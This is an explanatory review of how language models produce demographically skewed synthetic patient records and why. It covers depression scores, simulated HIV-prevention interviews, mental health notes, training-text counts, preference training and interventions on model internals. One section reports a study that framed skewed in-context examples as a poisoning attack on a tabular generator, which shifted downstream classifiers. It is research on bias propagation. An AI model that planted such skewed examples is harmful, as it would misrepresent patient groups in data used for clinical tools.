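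For income, by contrast, the models exaggerated a real difference. Low-income adults score 2.02 points higher for depression than high-income adults in the survey, but 4.75 points higher in the generated data. The typical low-income adult in the survey scores 3, which counts as little or no depression. The average low-income patient in the generated data scores just below the range for moderate depression.

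However, the prompts described low-income patients as on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, which also covers many disabled people. Among adults with similar incomes, those on Medicaid are more depressed. When Keough compared the generated patients with low-income adults on Medicaid, the inflation fell from 5.48 points to 4.21, about the same as for white patients. The generated difference between low- and high-income patients is still too large, because the real difference rises only to about 3.3 points in this comparison.

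### Transgender patients

All four models gave transgender patients higher depression scores than cisgender ones. The average difference was 2.7 points for women and 3.4 for men, but it ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini 3 Flash, so most of the models must produce a difference of the wrong size. Only 16 of the 28,800 responses reached the severe band, and GLM-4.7 wrote 14 of them. All 16 described transgender patients, so anyone searching these records for severe depression would find it only in transgender people.

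Nobody can say which model is closest to the truth. In 2022 another federal survey, the National Health Interview Survey, asked adults both the PHQ-8 questions and their gender identity, but no released file contains both sets of answers. Smaller studies have measured depression among transgender people, but Keough chose not to use them because they recruit mainly through gender clinics and advocacy groups, where people in distress are more likely to be found.

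*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports a similar association in OpenEvidence, a tool used by many American doctors that responds to cases instead of generating them. In the study, OpenEvidence recommended mental health screening in 22 to 24% of responses about patients labelled transgender, compared with 9% when the same cases had no label.

### Symptoms that go together differently

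Average scores can't show whether the models gave each group a plausible pattern of symptoms. For that, Keough calculated how strongly each pair of the eight symptoms rose and fell together within a group. This gives a table of correlations, *R*, for each group. The distance between groups *A* and *B* is

d(*A*, *B*) = √ Σ (*R*ᴬᵢⱼ − *R*ᴮᵢⱼ)²

where the sum runs over every pair of symptoms *i* and *j*. A distance of zero means that the symptoms go together in the same way in both groups. Because sicker groups could show different correlations for that reason alone, the comparison used subsets of patients with matching severity.

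Generated low- and high-income patients were 0.80 apart, while chance alone would rarely put them more than 0.19 apart. Transgender and cisgender groups were 0.41 to 0.54 apart. Racial groups differed from white patients by only 0.17 to 0.21, slightly more than chance would explain. These distances compare generated groups with one another, so they don't show whether real rich and poor patients differ in the same way. In a separate test that did use the survey, a simple statistical model in which one underlying factor drives all eight symptoms reproduced the real correlations with a typical error of 0.04. The error was 0.09 to 0.13 for the generated groups, with the four language models' responses pooled.

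The effects of different attributes are also not simply additive. Among high-income patients, for example, transgender women scored about 0.4 points lower than the separate effects of gender and income would predict. That difference is too small to notice in one record, but an audit that checks each attribute on its own will miss some errors that affect combinations of attributes.

### Why reading the cases doesn't reveal the problem

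Most of these records make sense individually. The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, requires low mood or loss of interest for a diagnosis of major depression. Keough therefore checked whether each response with a total of 10 or more scored at least 2 on either symptom. Of the 9,590 responses that reached 10, 2.7% failed, compared with 10.4% for scores redrawn at random from each model's usual answers. GLM-4.7 was the exception, failing about as often as chance would predict.

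A tired, low-income patient who sleeps badly and scores 9 is believable, and only the average over many such patients shows that the scores are too high. Reading individual records also won't show a reviewer that severe cases are missing. The DSM-5 check is narrow because it only applies a rule about two symptoms. Clinicians did not review the responses, and might have spotted oddities that this rule can't detect.

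Repeating the same prompt can produce records with different levels of severity. Two responses to the same clinical-style prompt fell into different severity bands 35% of the time, and two responses to the same self-description did so 32% of the time. More than half of these differences crossed the treatment threshold, so in about one pair in five, only one response indicated that the patient needed active treatment. Differences in severity band were least frequent for DeepSeek-V3, at 22 to 27%, and most frequent for GLM-4.7, at 38 to 45%.

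Keough counts this as a failure, and it is one if a developer treats a single response as a particular patient's score. It is less clearly a fault in a generated population, because a profile such as "single, low-income Black woman" fits many people with different symptoms. Going by the survey figures, two randomly chosen American adults would fall into different bands about 38% of the time, but on opposite sides of the treatment threshold only about 14% of the time, compared with about 20% for two responses to the same prompt. The amount of variation is therefore fairly realistic, but too much of it falls around the treatment threshold.

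Turning down the models' randomness doesn't solve this. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o-mini changed bands much less often, but largely because it kept repeating the same total, and GLM-4.7 was hardly more consistent than before.

### Sexual behaviour in HIV-prevention interviews

A questionnaire captures only how ill a patient is, but a simulated patient in conversation also needs habits, relationships and a past, which gives a model more room for stereotypes. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) describes a September 2026 medRxiv preprint in which researchers tested this by interviewing simulated patients about PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. They combined six demographic factors into 216 kinds of patient and ran 20 conversations for each, 4,320 in total, with a fixed set of questions.

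Anal sex featured in every gay man's case, 83% of bisexual men's and 3% of heterosexual men's. Gay men are more likely than heterosexual men to have anal sex, but these cases leave almost no overlap between the two groups, even though some gay men don't have anal sex and some heterosexual men do. Orientation predicts behaviour far more reliably in these cases than in real patients, whom a doctor considering PrEP needs to ask about their behaviour.

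The six factors together explained 32% of the variation in the patients' overall sexual risk. That figure is harder to judge because real HIV risk also varies between groups and Yesil gives no comparable percentage for real patients, so some of the 32% may reflect real differences. Education also explained about 59% of the variation in the patients' socioeconomic status (adjusted R² = 0.59). Real people with little education are poorer on average too, but again there is no real-world figure for comparison.

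In the preprint, two errors in how simulated patients portrayed women's drinking cancelled each other out. Each simulated patient consists of a written case that sets out the facts and a live conversation in which the model improvises the rest. Women drank more than men in the written cases, but the model portrayed them as drinking less when it improvised. An auditor who checked only the conversations would therefore have found no gender difference in drinking. If a developer corrected only the written cases, the conversations would show women drinking less than men.

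Demographics also predicted the answers to five of the nine improvised questions when the model used its own written cases, but to only two when it used control cases. This suggests that the written case introduces much of the bias, although some remains in the performance. Yesil notes that the audit covers only one medical scenario.

Models don't always portray groups differently. *Combating gender bias in generative large language models* found that the patients GPT-4 simulated for medical students had the wrong gender mix in most scenarios, but that the histories men and women gave did not differ significantly. Similar histories aren't necessarily accurate, though, because if a disease causes different symptoms in women and men, their histories should differ.

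### Drug use and wording in mental health notes

Written notes leave even more room for invented detail. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) built 12,960 short patient stories by varying age, gender, sexuality, ethnicity, diagnosis, medication, risks and past treatment. Two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, turned each story into four documents that a British mental health service might hold: an initial assessment, letters to or from a family doctor, a referral and a care plan. The patient was White British in a third of the stories and Afro-Caribbean in the rest, which were otherwise identical.

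Llama's notes mentioned marijuana 25 times for the White British patients and 1,189 times for the Afro-Caribbean ones. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean stories, so the rate was about 24 times as high. Cocaine was mentioned 259 and 1,857 times, a rate about 3.6 times as high. Mistral's notes rarely mentioned marijuana, with counts of 26 for the White British patients and 77 for the Afro-Caribbean ones, a rate about one and a half times as high. The prompts didn't mention drugs, so the models must have added them in response to the patient's ethnicity.

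The marijuana ratio needs some caution. Even at Llama's higher rate, at most 3 or 4% of the Afro-Caribbean patients' notes contain the word "marijuana". "Cannabis", the usual word in British medicine, appears far more often in Llama's notes, with 4,094 mentions. Sharoff and colleagues don't break that count down by ethnicity, so part of the difference could come from word choice. The cocaine figures show a difference in the same direction and don't have this problem.

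These notes would probably also pass a quick review. John Baker, a professor of mental health nursing and one of the authors, examined 192 of them and found the patients mostly realistic and the terminology suitable. To notice the drug references, someone has to count words across thousands of notes that differ only in ethnicity.

Baker found many other problems, mostly in Llama's notes. Some passages read like textbooks, and others like evidence for a court. One referral, for example, explained to a psychiatric team what a common antidepressant is. Sharoff and colleagues think the models imitate research papers, teaching materials and legal submissions because real patient notes were probably absent from their training data. The notes also tended to follow American practice, for example by recommending general psychotherapy first where Britain's health service would usually start with cognitive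 behavioural therapy. Some drug doses were too high.

Most of these faults affect every patient, but some affect particular groups. The models sometimes prescribed valproate to women of childbearing age, a practice doctors generally avoid because of the harm the drug can cause. The care plans also concentrated on clinical goals, although the prompt named a method that puts the patient's view first. Such plans leave little room for a patient's family, faith or culture. Zouakia and colleagues report similar problems in teaching cases, including patients whose cultural backgrounds were incomplete or oversimplified and stereotyped pairings of personal traits with jobs.

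### The groups portrayed least accurately

The audits tested different groups, so no single ranking covers severity, behaviour and wording. On severity, low-income patients have the largest measured error when the reference is everyone with a low income. When the reference is low-income Medicaid patients, their error is about the same as that of white patients. Asian patients have the largest error when it is measured in standard deviations of the real scores within each group. Their average generated score is 1.3 standard deviations too high, compared with 1.1 for white patients and 0.9 for Black patients.

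The models probably portray transgender patients worst overall. The generated records for this group vary most between models, include every severe case, and link symptoms differently from the records for cisgender patients. Because there is no national figure to compare against, this judgement rests on inconsistency between models rather than measured error.

The clearest distortions of behaviour concern gay men's sex lives and, in Llama's notes, drug use by Afro-Caribbean patients. The Afro-Caribbean result shows why checking severity scores alone isn't enough. Keough found that depression scores were inflated less for Black patients than for any other racial group, so an audit of those scores alone could have rated their portrayal the most accurate.

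Researchers have barely tested how generated records portray other groups. Keough had no suitable survey figures for multiracial adults and included no nonbinary profiles. Indigenous and LGBTQIA+ patients seldom appear in the generated cases about older people that Zouakia and colleagues reviewed, so auditors have few portrayals to check.

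## Why language models exaggerate links between disease and group

A language model learns which words tend to appear together, so the first place to look for the skew is its training text. If web pages mention sarcoidosis mostly alongside Black patients, a model trained on them will probably generate Black patients with sarcoidosis. Two 2024 studies tested this idea by counting words in large public text collections. Those collections are now old, and companies rarely disclose what their current models train on, but the counts show how much of the output the text alone can explain.

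### Diseases and groups in training text

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) searched RedPajama, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that imitates the training data of Meta's first Llama model. For each mention of the 18 diseases from the GPT-4 audit, it checked the surrounding 100 words for terms that indicate sex or race. About 43% of mentions had a gendered term nearby, but only 8% had a racial one, so models learn their links between race and disease from a small part of the text.

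The table compares each group's share of these nearby terms with its share of the US population.

| Group | Share of terms near a disease (%) | Share of US population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 45.7 | 12.1 |
| White | 37.7 | 57.8 |
| Hispanic | 7.9 | 18.7 |
| Asian | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Native American | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Men | 56.4 | 49.1 |
| Women | 43.6 | 50.9 |

Much like the models' output, the text had too many Black people and men and too few Hispanic people. Compared with real patients, Black people were over-represented in the text for every disease except hepatitis B. But the exaggeration was far greater in GPT-4's output, especially for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis.

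For some diseases, the text and the output err in opposite directions. The text under-represents women with rheumatoid arthritis and Hispanic people with tuberculosis, but GPT-4 generated too many of both. The text mentions women near HIV more often than their share of real patients would predict, but Huang and colleagues found almost no women in the HIV records that Llama 2-13B generated. Llama 2-13B is a successor to the model whose training data RedPajama imitates.

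Hansen and colleagues call their results "mixed" on whether text frequency is the main cause. Their counts are also crude. "Black" often refers to a colour, not a race, and a sentence about a man who discovered ovarian cancer counts as a link between men and the disease. Writers often mention race only when a person isn't white, which lowers the count for white people.

### From the text to the model

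Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, could compare models with their training text more directly because two of the model families they tested, Pythia and Mamba, were trained only on The Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection. They counted how often 89 diseases appeared near terms for six racial groups and three genders. They then put each disease and group into ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America", and recorded the model's score for each sentence. A higher score means the model is more likely to produce that wording.

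The average scores rank the groups for each disease. Chen and colleagues compared this ranking with the one from the text and, for the 15 diseases with good US survey data, with real prevalence. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which checks every pair of groups:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For Pythia and Mamba, τ between the model's ranking and real prevalence was close to zero at every model size. τ between the model's ranking and the text was usually higher, particularly for gender, so the models had learned something about how people write about disease but very little about its real prevalence in each group.

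The models still matched the text only loosely. The most-mentioned racial group was often not the one the model ranked first, and larger models followed the text's gender pattern less closely than smaller ones.

Other open models matched real prevalence no better. None scored above 0.35, and the median score was −0.05. Mistral 7B's rankings did not reflect a stable store of medical facts, because they changed with the language of the templates. It ranked women first for all 89 diseases in Chinese and men first for all 89 in French.

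These scores also may not reliably predict which patients a model generates. Llama 3 70B ranked women above men for all 15 diseases with survey data, including hypertension, while the smaller and older Llama 2 models generated mostly male patients with hypertension. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap, but a sentence's score also depends on how common its words are in general.

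Counting can only show that training text and output resemble each other. Changing the text and training again is a better test of cause, and Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*. They trained three model designs on each of three text collections, one medical and two general, using 89 billion tokens each time. The nine models then completed the openings of Wikipedia passages about people, and a classifier labelled the tone positive, neutral or negative.

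Models trained on the medical collection showed no significant change in tone for either gender compared with the original passages, while some models trained on general text showed one. Models with different designs also differed from one another when trained on the same text. This is decent evidence that training text affects how a model writes about groups but isn't the only influence. However, the experiment measured tone, which may not follow the same pattern as the mix of patients in generated data.

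Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may also learn from text to connect race to illness through a third idea, such as poverty. Counts of how often a disease and a group are mentioned together would miss this link. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, found similar indirect links for sex. They took the social histories of 958 French hospital patients, removed the gendered wording and asked nine models to guess each patient's sex. Several models associated smoking, drinking and retirement with men, and being a student with women.

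This might help explain the pattern for hypertension. The Pile mentions men near hypertension 252,795 times and women 248,741 times, almost an even split. A model that treats smoking and drinking as part of a typical hypertension case could still generate a male patient. That is a guess, because Ngo and colleagues didn't ask the models to generate patients.

### Sharpening towards the typical patient

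A model could learn the right proportions and still generate the wrong mix, because a request for one patient tends to produce a typical one. Suppose that a group's share in the model's learned distribution is *p*. A simple formula for its share of the output, *q*, is

*q* = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

When *a* is 1, the output matches what the model learned. As *a* rises above 1, the larger group's share of patients grows, and when *a* is very large, nearly every patient belongs to that group.

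Rheumatoid arthritis fits the formula well. Women are 74% of real patients and 99% of Yi-34B's records that state a sex, and the formula turns 74% into 99% when *a* is about 4.1. The table applies the same *a* to other diseases. Its last column gives the starting share that the formula would need to produce the model's actual output.

| Disease and group | Real share (%) | Share after sharpening (%) | Yi-34B's share (%) | Starting share needed (%) |
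|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis, women | 74 | 99 | 99 | 74 |
| Multiple sclerosis, women | 76 | 99 | 78 | 58 |
| Major depression, women | 63 | 90 | 46 | 49 |
| Hypertension, men | 52 | 59 | 95 | 67 |
| Huntington disease, men | 50 | 50 | 80 | 58 |

This calculation is illustrative, because Huang and colleagues did not estimate *a*, which may differ between diseases. But it shows that sharpening the real proportions can't explain the hypertension result. An *a* of 4.1 raises men's share only from 52% to 59%, while 95% of Yi-34B's hypertension records are male. To reach 95% with that *a*, the model would have to start from a distribution already about 67% male.

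For the other three diseases, the starting share of men also has to be higher than the real share, by 8 to 18 percentage points. A general tilt towards men, followed by sharpening, would produce this pattern. The calculation can't confirm that explanation, because some starting share will fit almost any output.

The racial skew is even harder to explain by sharpening. Among the five groups for which Chen and colleagues print figures, white people make up 50% of the racial mentions near hypertension in The Pile, and Black people make up 29%. Sharpening those shares with the same *a* would give about ten white patients for every Black one, but Yi-34B made 77% of its hypertension patients Black. Yi-34B didn't train on The Pile alone, but its training text would have needed a very different racial balance for sharpening to produce that result.

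### How preference training narrows the output

Language models may exaggerate these links partly because of how developers turn a raw model into an assistant. After the initial training on text, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers. Many then add preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind rated better.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters favour familiar text even when it is no better. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters still tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability. The weight of this preference, α, was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's.

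Their derivation leads to the same kind of formula as above. Let *p*(*y*) be the raw model's probability of writing answer *y*. The reward that training tries to maximise is the answer's true quality plus a bonus for familiarity:

reward(*y*) = quality(*y*) + α log *p*(*y*)

Training also penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities, with a strength β. The best trade-off between the two gives each answer a new probability proportional to

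*p*(*y*) × exp(reward(*y*) / β) = *p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(*y*) / β)

If many answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels out. Each answer's probability is then proportional to its original probability raised to the power *a* = 1 + α/β, which is above 1 whenever raters favour familiar text. A case about a woman with hypertension is as good as one about a man, so the raters' preference for familiar text could determine which one the model writes more often. An *a* of 4.1 would require α to be about three times β.

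However, the derivation applies to whole answers, not to the patient's sex alone. If a model has a few stock male patients but spreads its female patients over many versions, each male version is more probable than each female one, so sharpening favours the male versions. With an *a* of 4.1 and a real split of 52 to 48, the output would become 95% male if women's records had only about 2.3 times as many equally likely versions as men's. Sharpening could therefore create much of a male default by itself if male patients are more uniform in the raw model, but Huang and colleagues' counts can't show whether they are.

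Zhang and colleagues also give evidence that models retain a broader distribution than their single answers suggest. Repeated requests to name a US state mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. But when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in the RedPajama dataset.

Studies of open models have since measured where in training answers become less varied. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compares four stages of OLMo-2-7B, a model whose intermediate versions are public, and reports less varied answers after every stage of further training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared different training routes for the later Olmo 3. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

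The reasoning model lost 62% of the raw model's variety during fine-tuning on examples, before any preference training. Those examples came from only two other models. The ordinary assistant was fine-tuned on examples from more varied sources and lost 38%, then lost another 23% of the original variety in preference training. Both models kept little more than a third of the raw model's variety. Preference training is therefore only part of the explanation, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can reduce variety more.

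Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the reasoning model from writing out its reasoning, but the variety did not return. If the same holds for patient cases, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini may have done poorly more because of their training than because of the reasoning they write before each case.

The wording of the answers often stayed varied or became more varied, while their meaning converged. Similarly, a thousand patient records could be worded differently but describe much the same man. But Karouzos and colleagues didn't count demographic groups, and they say that doing so would require separate tests.

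Further training does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples can leave the output either less or more varied than the data it should imitate, depending on the model and dataset. That may be why Yi-34B got the sex ratio nearly right for multiple sclerosis but exaggerated it for rheumatoid arthritis.

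### Changing the patient's sex inside a model

Researchers can also look for the link between disease and group inside the model itself. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-7B-Instruct in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, using the prompts from the GPT-4 audit. The model's skew was similar to GPT-4's, with women making up 98% of the sarcoidosis patients and 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients it generated.

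A model like this processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a set of numbers called activations, which carry what the model has worked out so far. The researchers changed those numbers in four steps:

1. They gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for the word "Male" at each layer.
2. They gave it a prompt for a patient with a disease that it usually assigns to women.
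3. At one token and one layer, they replaced the prompt's activations with the saved ones.
4. They measured how much the probability of the word "Male" rose in the patient's description, then repeated the swap at other tokens and layers.

They measured the effect with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (*p*\* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

*p* is the probability of "Male" before the swap and *p*\* is the probability after it. If the swap raises the probability from 2% to 51%, the score is 0.5, because the increase of 49 percentage points is half of the 98 needed to reach 100%.

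Across six diseases, the strongest effect came at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name. Swapping the activations there at normal strength did not change the sex of the generated patients with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis, but swapping them at double strength or more made every patient male. The text remained about as fluent as before. In the published example, a 42-year-old Sarah Johnson with multiple sclerosis became a 45-year-old John Smith with the same three diagnoses.

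The name of a disease can carry the same signal. When the researchers scaled up activations from "prostate", these also turned patients male. Activations from "pre-eclampsia" raised women's share of colon cancer patients from 8% to 96% without scaling. The signal from "prostate" also worked outside medicine, changing "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people in jobs such as nurse or secretary. OLMo therefore seems to use a general representation of gender that a disease's name can trigger, instead of storing a separate sex ratio for each disease.

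The model made 69% of its sarcoidosis patients Black, compared with about 38% of real patients, and 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with about 21%. Swaps at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20 changed the racial mix, but no single layer affected race as much as layer 18 affected gender. Swapping several neighbouring layers together had a larger effect, which suggests that the information about race is spread across more layers.

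These experiments show where in the model a researcher can change the sex of the patient it describes, but not how the model came to associate sarcoidosis with women. The results should also be treated with caution because the change required doubling the activations to a strength the model doesn't normally produce at that point. The work covers only one fairly small model.

### Is the typical patient a correct answer?

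A developer could object that none of this is an error. The prompt asks for one patient, and because most people with lupus are women, a woman is the best single answer. If the same question is asked in a thousand separate conversations, it is sensible to give the same answer each time. On this view, the person who treats those answers as a sample of patients is at fault.

The objection has some force. A teacher who wants one ordinary case of lupus has no reason to complain if the patient is a woman, and a model can't balance a set of records when it generates each one separately. The objection also explains why many models generate almost only female patients for diseases that mostly affect women.

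Models often generate patients from a group other than the largest, so they aren't simply returning the typical patient. Ernie's hypertension cases in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* and Yi-34B's depression cases were mostly men, although most of the real patients they were compared with were women. Keough's models likewise produced mild depression more often than the few or no symptoms that most adults report.

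The excess of Black patients may come from mistaking the group with the highest rate of a disease for the group that most patients belong to. In the survey data that Chen and colleagues use, about 32% of Black adults and 24% of white adults have hypertension. Because the white population is nearly five times as large, white patients still outnumber Black patients by more than three to one.

Medical writing often emphasises the difference in disease rates between groups, as DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did. A model that picks the group with the highest rate would generate far too many Black patients with hypertension, as most of the larger models did. This explanation doesn't fit multiple myeloma, though, because the models generated too few Black patients with the disease despite their higher risk.

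A thousand copies of the typical patient make a bad dataset for training or testing another model, even when that patient would be a correct answer to a request for a single vignette.

### What remains unproved

Researchers have not yet traced one of these associations from particular documents to a skewed set of patients, but they can do this for other habits of language models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring "Elias/lighthouse" pattern in generated fiction to 3,053 stories used in the later training of one open model.

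In a comparable test for sarcoidosis, researchers would change how often the training text links the disease to Black women, retrain the model and again count how many of the patients it generates are Black women. Counting at each stage of training would show how much of the skew was already in the raw model and how much came from turning it into an assistant. The Olmo models would suit this work because their developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. Outsiders can't run the test on GPT-4 because its developer has not disclosed its training data.

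## How real records used as input pass on their bias

A developer with access to real patient records can put some of them in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them. Either way, the output depends less on the associations that the model learned from general text. But real records have flaws too. They describe the patients that one hospital happened to treat, and they reflect its doctors' diagnoses and wording. A model that imitates the records well will also reproduce these flaws.

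### Skewed examples in the prompt

In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a model copies a skew in its in-context examples. They tested four open models: Granite-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B. For each setting, a model generated 5,000 table rows, two per request, with a fresh draw of examples every ten requests. The tests that varied the number of examples used Adult, a public set of American census records with columns such as age, race, job and income. This isn't health data, but there is no obvious reason a model would treat the proportions in a patient table differently.

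The researchers first found each model's default by asking it for rows without giving any examples. They then fed those rows back as examples, with the race changed to Black in a chosen fraction of them, and measured the share of Black people in the output. In all four models, that share rose in nearly a straight line with the share in the examples. The output stayed closer to the model's default with 20 examples and followed the examples much more closely with 80.

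The slope β measures how far the output moves from the default when the examples move away from it. A slope of 0 means the examples have no effect on the output, and a slope of 1 means the output reproduces their skew in full. In every model, β rose as the number of examples grew.

The models also copied links between columns. In one test, Recasens and colleagues asked for equal numbers of men and women, gave half the men in the examples a high income and varied the share of women who had one. The share of generated women with a high income followed the examples, while the share of men mostly stayed near half. Qwen-70B responded most strongly. Mistral-7B was less precise and also changed the men's incomes, although the men in the examples had stayed the same.

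Granite-8B even reproduced a pattern that appeared only in combinations of sex and race. In the examples, high incomes were more common among Black women and white men than among white women and Black men, but the averages for each sex and each race did not show this difference. The pattern in the output grew stronger with more examples. A developer who balanced a patient sample by sex and race could therefore still pass on an error that affects only older Black women, for instance.

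### When more examples help and when they hurt

More examples make the output resemble the sample more closely, which is usually why developers add them. Recasens and colleagues point out that the same process passes on more of the sample's skew. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on which is further from the reference population, the sample or the model's default. For one group's share of the records, a simple version of the relationship is

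output share = default share + β × (share in examples − default share)

Suppose women are 48% of real patients with hypertension but only 20% of those in a hospital's sample. The table shows the result for two models with different defaults. The slopes are assumed because Recasens and colleagues plot their slopes without printing the values, and fit them to distances between whole distributions rather than to one group's share.

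| Model's default share of women | Output with 20 examples (β = 0.5) | Output with 80 examples (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| 40% | 30% | 22% |

The extra examples narrow the representation gap from −35.5 to −29.5 points for the first model but widen it from −18 to −26 for the second. Neither model exceeds the hospital's 20% with more examples, since a slope of 1 would only reproduce the sample. Many models generate so few women for hypertension that even a skewed sample could be an improvement, but a developer can't know that without first measuring the model's default output.

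A sample can also be skewed by chance. For comparison with their altered prompts, Recasens and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 80 records from a real diabetes dataset. The diabetes rate was higher among older patients than among those aged 21 to 30, but the difference ranged from about 8 to 51 percentage points in 95% of the sets. In a thyroid dataset, even the direction of the difference between age groups varied between sets. A developer with only 80 real records, the situation this method is meant for, cannot average out this variation.

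Chance affects small groups the most. If a group makes up 3% of patients, 20 randomly chosen records will include nobody from it 54% of the time. With 80 records, that falls to 9%, but the two or three patients who do appear must represent the whole group.

### What a classifier learns from the output

Recasens and colleagues also trained classifiers on the generated rows and tested them on real people. Here they framed the skew as an attack in which a malicious contributor replaces 30% or 60% of the 80 examples. For diabetes, the planted records all describe people aged 21 to 30 who have the disease, with plausible blood sugar and weight. A specialist clinic would supply a similar sample without any attacker if the only young people it saw were already ill.

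The table shows, in percentage points, how much more common diabetes is among older patients than among those aged 21 to 30. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, but its printed signs fit only this reading.) A classifier trained on real records predicts diabetes 29 points more often for the older group.

| Generator | Gap in generated rows, none planted | Gap in generated rows, 60% planted | Classifier's gap, none planted | Classifier's gap, 60% planted |
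|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 21 | −3 | 32 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 25 | −2 | 19 | 9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 33 | 12 | 27 | 20 |
| Qwen-70B | 70 | 20 | 37 | 19 |

The planted records shifted every generator and every classifier in the intended direction, but the classifiers shifted less. The generated data became wrong about who gets diabetes, yet a fairness check based on equal rates across groups would score this as an improvement, because the gap between age groups shrank. With 30% planted records, the classifier trained on Qwen-70B's rows matched the real 29-point gap exactly, but only because the planted skew offset Qwen-70B's exaggeration of the gap.

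Overall performance scores did little to reveal the bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, the diabetes classifiers scored between 0.69 and 0.73 without planted records and between 0.68 and 0.76 with 60% planted. The thyroid classifiers all shifted towards classifying younger patients as high-risk, and three of the four also became less accurate. They had performed poorly even without planted records, scoring at most 0.57, compared with 0.86 for a classifier trained on real records.

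The largest effects came from Compas, a dataset of American criminal records used to predict reoffending. The racial gap in predictions grew from 5 to 35 points with Mistral-7B's data and from 34 to 57 with Qwen-70B's, while accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Hiding race from the classifier reduced the gap but did not stop it from growing, since other columns carried some of the same information. The skew still reached the output when the researchers removed the instruction to mirror the examples.

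Two of the paper's tables conflict on one of these results. For Granite-8B on Compas with the same type of classifier, the gap grows from 12 to 29 points in one table and shrinks from 52 to 41 in the other. Tests on bank customers also found a clear skew in the generated rows, but it had only a small effect on the classifier trained on one model's data and almost none on the classifier trained on the other's. The evidence that skew passes from examples to generated data is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much of it a classifier then learns.

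### More columns, weaker links

A model given real records may still fail to learn the relationships in them. Lin and colleagues gave o1 real intensive care data as a pattern and requested equal numbers of patients from each demographic group, with the columns that best predicted death. Mortality predictions from models trained on the output got worse as the number of columns grew. Tested on real patients, they scored 0.82 with 5 columns, 0.81 with 10, 0.69 with 15 and 0.53 with 20, where 0.5 is chance. Generating 10,000 records instead of 1,000 raised the 10-column score to 0.92.

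The number of relationships to get right grows much faster than the number of columns. Five columns form 10 pairs, 20 form 190, and the full set of 83 forms 3,403. With all 83 columns, o1 reproduced the sex ratio and the length of hospital stays almost perfectly. It did worst on bilirubin, creatinine and a measure of blood clotting, which doctors use to spot failing livers and kidneys.

Lin and colleagues found that individual columns matched the real ones about equally well across racial groups, but they did not compare the links between columns for each group. A link that differs in a small group is probably even harder to reproduce, because few patients in the real data show it.

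### What fine-tuning learns from a hospital

Fine-tuning can use a hospital's entire archive, so chance matters less than it does with 80 examples. Systematic errors remain, and they can affect the mix of patients, how they are portrayed and the links to outcomes.

Unequal access to care affects which patients appear in the records, because people who never reach the hospital leave none. It can also distort how the patients who do appear are portrayed. If uninsured patients come in only when they are very ill, a model fine-tuned on their records will portray uninsured patients in general as very ill.

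Under-diagnosis affects the links between symptoms and diagnoses in health records. In the English surveys that Barr and colleagues analysed, most people with signs of depression had no diagnosis, especially in deprived areas. A model trained on such patients' records would learn that low mood and poor sleep in someone from a deprived area usually don't lead to a diagnosis of depression. Adding more patients from deprived areas would repeat the error more often. Some generators try to break such links during training, as a later section describes.

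The wording of clinical notes is another source of bias. *SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found unequal rates of stigmatizing language about different groups of patients in these notes. When a model is fine-tuned on such notes, its training data includes a doctor's habit of doubting certain patients' accounts as well as the patients' symptoms. It is unclear how much of this reaches the output. Recasens and colleagues leave a comparison between in-context examples and fine-tuning to future work, so there is no slope like β for fine-tuned models.

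Training on a very large number of patients doesn't remove the problem. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* reports that its generated patients included too many women. The generator handled common metabolic conditions well but had difficulty with neuropsychiatric conditions in men and rare cancers in women, apparently because it favoured frequent patterns. In some of its five runs, men and women also developed diseases in a biologically implausible order. Predictions for the whole cohort can stay accurate despite such errors.

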